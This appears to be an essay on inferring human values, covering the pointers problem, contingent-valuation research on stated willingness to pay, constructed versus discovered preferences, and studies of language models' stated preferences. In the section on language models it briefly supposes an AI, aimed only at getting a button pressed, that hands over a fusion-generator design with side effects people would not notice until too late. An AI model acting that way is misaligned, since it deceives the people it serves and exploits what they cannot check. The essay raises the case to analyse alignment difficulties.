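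Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result depends on not knowing how a person's mistakes relate to their aims. Wentworth describes an agent whose choices don't reveal its values even though it makes no mistakes. The agent reasons by Bayesian probability, has a model of causes and effects, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the agent's utility is M + cH, where M covers everything its actions can affect, H is the happiness of a stranger it will never influence, and c is how much it cares about that stranger. The expected value of cH is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent compares actions. The agent therefore makes the same choices whether c is large, zero or negative. It only has to work out what its actions would change, so it doesn't need to think about the stranger.

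Choices also don't always reveal whether someone values a thing or only the signs of it. Suppose a friend is happy 90% of the time when smiling and 20% of the time when not. Ana values the friend's happiness at 10 and unhappiness at 0. Her brother cares only about smiles, and values a smile at 9 and its absence at 2. Ana's expected value is also 9 with a smile and 2 without one, so she and her brother make the same choices. Their choices differ if someone offers to pay the friend to smile, which would please only her brother. But a third person who valued every smile except a paid one would again choose as Ana does. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth shows that we can always average over the latent variables to get a utility function on observations and actions alone that produces exactly the same behaviour.

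Ana could say that she wants her friend to be happy and not just to look happy. If she is sincere, this rules out her brother's values. However, "happy" names a variable in her model, and a listener still has to know what counts as happiness in the real world. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't solve this either. She would have to predict all the effects of each action, using an accurate model in which the action makes sense. Someone from before modern science, asked to approve genetic engineering, might have had no place for it in their model of the world.

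Some values concern things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Several readers saw no difficulty, since if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, makes the case harder. Suppose people try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this is their main reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could react in at least three ways:

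- keep their values and drop the explanation
- drop every value they had explained by ghosts, leaving such things as beauty and physical pleasure
- try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway

Nothing they said while they believed in ghosts determines which reaction is right. They might not trust their first reaction, and might want help thinking it over.

Demski's more ordinary example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A helper who understood each of those problems, but had no concept of depression, would not know what people meant when they asked to be less depressed. The helper shouldn't just convince them that their depression has gone. Demski suggests that a helper should use whichever model the person believes is most accurate. This need not be the person's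 own model, since most of us would trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed we are over our own, even if we couldn't follow the psychiatrist's theory.

### Replies to the pointers problem

Some readers doubted that people have such values at all. One pointed out that people in rich countries say they care about distant strangers but give them very little, and concluded that people mostly value a flattering picture of themselves. Small donations are good evidence that people give strangers little weight compared with their own comfort, but not that they give them none. They also don't show how much people value strangers whom no donation could reach. Another reader proposed measuring the effort people put into helping, including their votes and lobbying. Wentworth replied that choices carry too little information. If someone can give a dollar to any one of many people,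 their choice shows whom they ranked highest, but not how they value the rest.

Another reader argued that we dislike being fooled only because illusions usually break. On this account, we want a friend to be really happy because a friend who is pretending will eventually tell us, and we will be upset. This probably explains part of the feeling, but it doesn't fit cases where nobody will ever find out. Wentworth imagines paying to have our names engraved on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. Most people would mind if someone left the names off, even though they could never find out.

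Another objection rests on the fact that people's values are less definite than the agent's. One reader compared models of what a person wants to fractions that approximate pi. The fraction 22/7 is easier to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the only correct approximation, and there may likewise be many acceptable models of a person's wants. Wentworth accepts that a person's preferences are probably incomplete, but a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, and each function in the set still depends on things the person can't observe.

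Since then, language models have made part of the problem look easier. A reader noted that a robot running on such a model can tell which butter we mean when we ask it to pass the butter. This is a fair point about concepts that people share and talk about. Wentworth answers that understanding a request is different from aiming at what it describes. An AI whose only goal was to get someone to press a button could understand perfectly what they meant by a safe fusion generator, and still give them a design with side effects they wouldn't notice until after pressing it.

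Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, gives a reason to expect even a system that models people very well to miss their values. Human values appear only at a certain level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A system rewarded only for accurate prediction has an incentive to move to a more detailed level, where nothing corresponds to "what Ana wants".

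Demski and Kosoy both think the answer must start from the person's own beliefs. Demski says that if an AI believed the moon was made of cheese, people would be right to distrust its plans even if it had copied their values perfectly. Kosoy adds that a person is a learner who never had a fixed model of the world. Their values need only apply to the rough outline that all their hypotheses share, and the person can fill in the details later. This explains how someone can discover atoms and still care about trees. It helps less when a discovery removes part of the outline, as it does for the believers in ghosts.

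### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied stated values most closely in contingent valuation, which means asking people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon funded research on whether such answers are accurate. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked visitors to shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each person read only one figure for the number of birds.

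| Birds saved | Share of all the birds, as described | Average offer | Median offer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The average offer comes to 4 cents a bird for 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent a bird for 200,000. Individual offers varied so much that the true difference in average offer between the smallest and largest programmes could be anywhere from about −$21 to $37. Even a $37 increase would be small for a hundred times as many birds.

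Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames the bird survey more than the people who answered it. The questionnaire also gave percentages, and "much less than 1%" and "about 2%" may both have sounded like very few. When Carson removed the most extreme offers, the amount offered rose by about $8.50 for each extra per cent of the birds, which is more than chance would explain. In a later experiment, 87 people thought aloud while answering the same questions. Their average offers were $84, $62 and $122, but without the two largest offers the averages were $54, $62 and $88, which is the expected order. Carson also counts over 30 other tests that compare separate groups, and argues that careful surveys usually get larger offers for larger benefits. He concedes that the original bird study is evidence against this.

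People may also answer a different question from the one written in the survey. Carson imagines a survey in which one group can pay to buy a habitat that protects five endangered species, while another group reads that the same habitat protects two. The second group may realise that the land would protect all five anyway. It would then be reasonable for both groups to offer similar amounts.

Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, list thirteen explanations for why people's offers to pay barely rise with the size of the benefit. Some are consistent with ordinary preferences. For example, in one study of giant pandas, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. Another explanation is that people are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good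 cause, regardless of how many birds it protects. An elicitor who took such an offer as the value of the birds would get the direction of the preference right but the amount wrong.

Lopes and Kipperberg's own survey asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an oil spill in the Arctic. The average was 1,086 kroner for a small spill and 1,869 for a very large one. Of the four sizes tested, only these two extremes produced clearly different averages. Spill size had more effect on the answers once Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for how likely people thought the plan was to work and excluded people whose later answers showed a problem. They recommend looking at the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance. The usual measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people would pay for each one per cent change in the benefit. Other economists have suggested 0.2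 or 0.5 as an adequate minimum. Elasticity was about 0.02 in the bird study, where a value of 0.2 would have raised the average from $80 to about $200.

The difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies and found that the stated amount was typically 1.35 times the real one. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found a median ratio of 1.41 in 87 studies, but an average of 2.11 because a few studies had much higher ratios. For ordinary consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) found an average bias of only 21%, and that asking for a price directly worked better than inferring it from choices between products.

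Researchers can reduce the bias. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 with some correction and 1.58 without. Individual corrections are less dependable. The most popular is "cheap talk", a short script that warns people about the bias before they answer. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025) examined twelve tests of cheap talk and found that it worked in three and had mixed results in four.

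Real payments are an imperfect standard too. Someone who values a cleaner river may pay less than it is worth to them because they expect others to pay. And nobody can compare stated values with real payments when the thing valued is the happiness of people they will never meet.

### Constructed or discovered

If an irrelevant number can change people's answers, they may have had no preference before the question. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 students whether they would buy each of several products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost all offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine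 wine than for an ordinary one. They seem to have had an order of preference but no fixed dollar value for each product. Someone asking Ana about two flats should therefore trust her ranking more than the $60 or $90 she attaches to it.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and others conclude that people often construct a preference while answering a question, from whatever the question brings to mind. The economist Charles Plott defends the opposite view, the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, and that the mistakes in their early answers fade.

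Some evidence favours discovery. Lopes and Kipperberg report that people who know and use an environmental good tend to respond more to how much of it is on offer. The foreword to the monograph by Desvousges and colleagues describes an early experiment in which stated and real payments for strawberries, which people often buy, did not differ significantly.

But in another of Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's experiments, practice didn't remove the influence of the first number people considered. Students named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise nine times. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The gap persisted even though the students knew what the noise was like. Later experiments by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) and by Maniadis, Tufano and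 List (2014) found much weaker effects, so the original figures probably exaggerate this influence.

Both views are probably right about different things. People need feedback to discover their preferences. Ana can learn whether she minds the noisy flat by spending a night there, so the elicitor has good reason to offer her one before asking again. But when the question is how much she cares about a tenant she will never meet, or about birds in a distant pond, no experience will show her that her first answer was wrong, so the elicitor has to rely on her reasons.

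### Predicting the rest from a sample

No elicitor could ask about everything, so most of a person's values will always have to be predicted. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin or seen how they behave around scorpions. He infers this from other things people value, such as their health.

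His explanation is that people value many things for what they lead to. If o is an outcome, r(o) is its value for its own sake, and x₁ to xₙ are the things it affects, its total value is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

The impact of o on x is the expected value of what happens to x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The expected value is −4 with the vaccination and −10 without it, so the impact is 6. If a sore arm is worth −1, the vaccination is worth 5 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth −1. The probabilities must describe what the vaccination would cause. Otherwise, if people at high risk were more likely to get vaccinated, the formula could make vaccination look harmful.

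A utility function can give one number to being vaccinated and another to avoiding flu, but it can't record that Miriam wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu. Such reasons matter when circumstances change. If the elicitor had noted that Ana wanted a short commute so that her evenings would be free, the note would still have been useful after her office closed.

The structure helps most with questions nobody asked, including questions about disasters that have never happened. It also helps with features Ana didn't notice, since an elicitor who knows that damp causes illness can infer that she would mind it. But someone must still find out what she values for its own sake, and inferring this from her choices is uncertain. Miriam, for example, may have been vaccinated because her employer required it. De Font-Reaulx says that human values only seem irreducibly complex, yet some items on his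 list, such as preserving the tiger or proving Fermat's last theorem, don't obviously serve any further end. The language models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested usually generalized from the superficial feature of a person's choices instead of the value behind them, so a system may not find the structure even where it exists.

De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what to do about false beliefs. Suppose someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless. The formula gives smoking a positive value if it uses their own probabilities and a negative value if it uses accurate ones. It doesn't specify whether an assistant should act on what the person wants or on what they would want if they knew more.

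### Reasons, roles and good enough answers

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to collect. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and others object to defining human values as preferences, an approach AI research adopted from rational choice theory. They argue that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, and that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also finds the standard concept of preference insufficient, and looks for values in the mental representations that guide learning and emotion. In 2025, Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others proposed "thick models of value", which would record what a person finds worth caring about and why, so that a system could distinguish lasting values from passing wants.

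A norm can protect Ana when her stated preferences don't. A good letting agent tells every client about damp, whether or not the client has mentioned it, and doesn't offer a flat whose last tenant the landlord forced out illegally. The agent can do this without a theory of Ana's values. But norms rarely settle how much travelling time a quiet flat is worth to her. Somebody has to ask her, and her reply will be a preference. Reasons also have to come from people, who can invent them as easily as they can invent prices.

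Armstrong aims for an adequate synthesis of a person's partial preferences rather than a complete account of their values. A synthesis is adequate if the person could accept it and it avoids disaster. This standard is sensible where the person has no preference, because several ways of filling the gap may be equally acceptable. It is much riskier for things the person can't observe, because a world with a hidden genocide would look adequate to someone who saw only pictures of it.

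Armstrong also proposes the hypothesis, which Demski discusses, that there are no "indescribable hellworlds". This means that for every terrible world, somebody could state an objection that would make people reject it. If the hypothesis is true, the task is to search for such objections before acting, but an objection helps only if somebody finds it in time.

### What language models say they prefer

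Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The functions fitted larger models' choices better, and those choices were also more consistent. Forced choices can't reveal gaps in preferences, though, as Benavoli and colleagues showed for people.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' expressed preferences changed a great deal with the format of the question. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values models stated with the actions they selected in particular situations, and found frequent mismatches that varied by model and situation. Both studies tested models older than the current ones, but they suggest that, for models as for people, a good fit within one format is weak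 evidence of a preference that holds outside it.

### Checks to run before relying on an answer

Someone who has to act on stated preferences can first test them with checks that don't require a theory of value. Most of these checks take a few minutes.

- Reword the question and ask it again some weeks later. Carson describes an American poll in which 22% of people seemed to say that the Holocaust never happened. The question contained a double negative, and the figure fell to 1% when the pollsters reworded it.
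- Change the amount. If Ana would pay the same for one quiet night a month as for twenty, her figure expresses a liking for quiet and not its price. It is best to give amounts as plain numbers, since percentages can make very different amounts sound alike.
- Change the starting figure. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, gave three groups different opening bids for better health before asking for exact amounts. An elicitor with only one client can vary the opening figure across similar questions.
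- Ask what the person took the question to mean, and whether they believed that the thing would really happen.
- Let the answer cost something, or at least ask how sure the person is. Ana could put down a small deposit, or spend a night in the flat.
- Ask whether the person would still want the outcome if it only looked that way and they never found out. For anything whose existence is in doubt, ask what they would want if it turned out not to exist.
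- Have someone with no stake in the result look for facts that the description left out, and show them to the person before the decision.

The elicitor's next step depends on why an answer changed. If Ana learned about the damp and says her first ranking was a mistake, the elicitor should replace it. If the starting figure changed the price she gave but not her ranking, the elicitor should keep the ranking and discard the price. If her ranking changes with the wording and she can't say which version she trusts, the elicitor should leave the pair unranked. And if she says she cares about the last tenant, the elicitor should find out what happened to the tenant, because asking Ana more questions won't reveal it.
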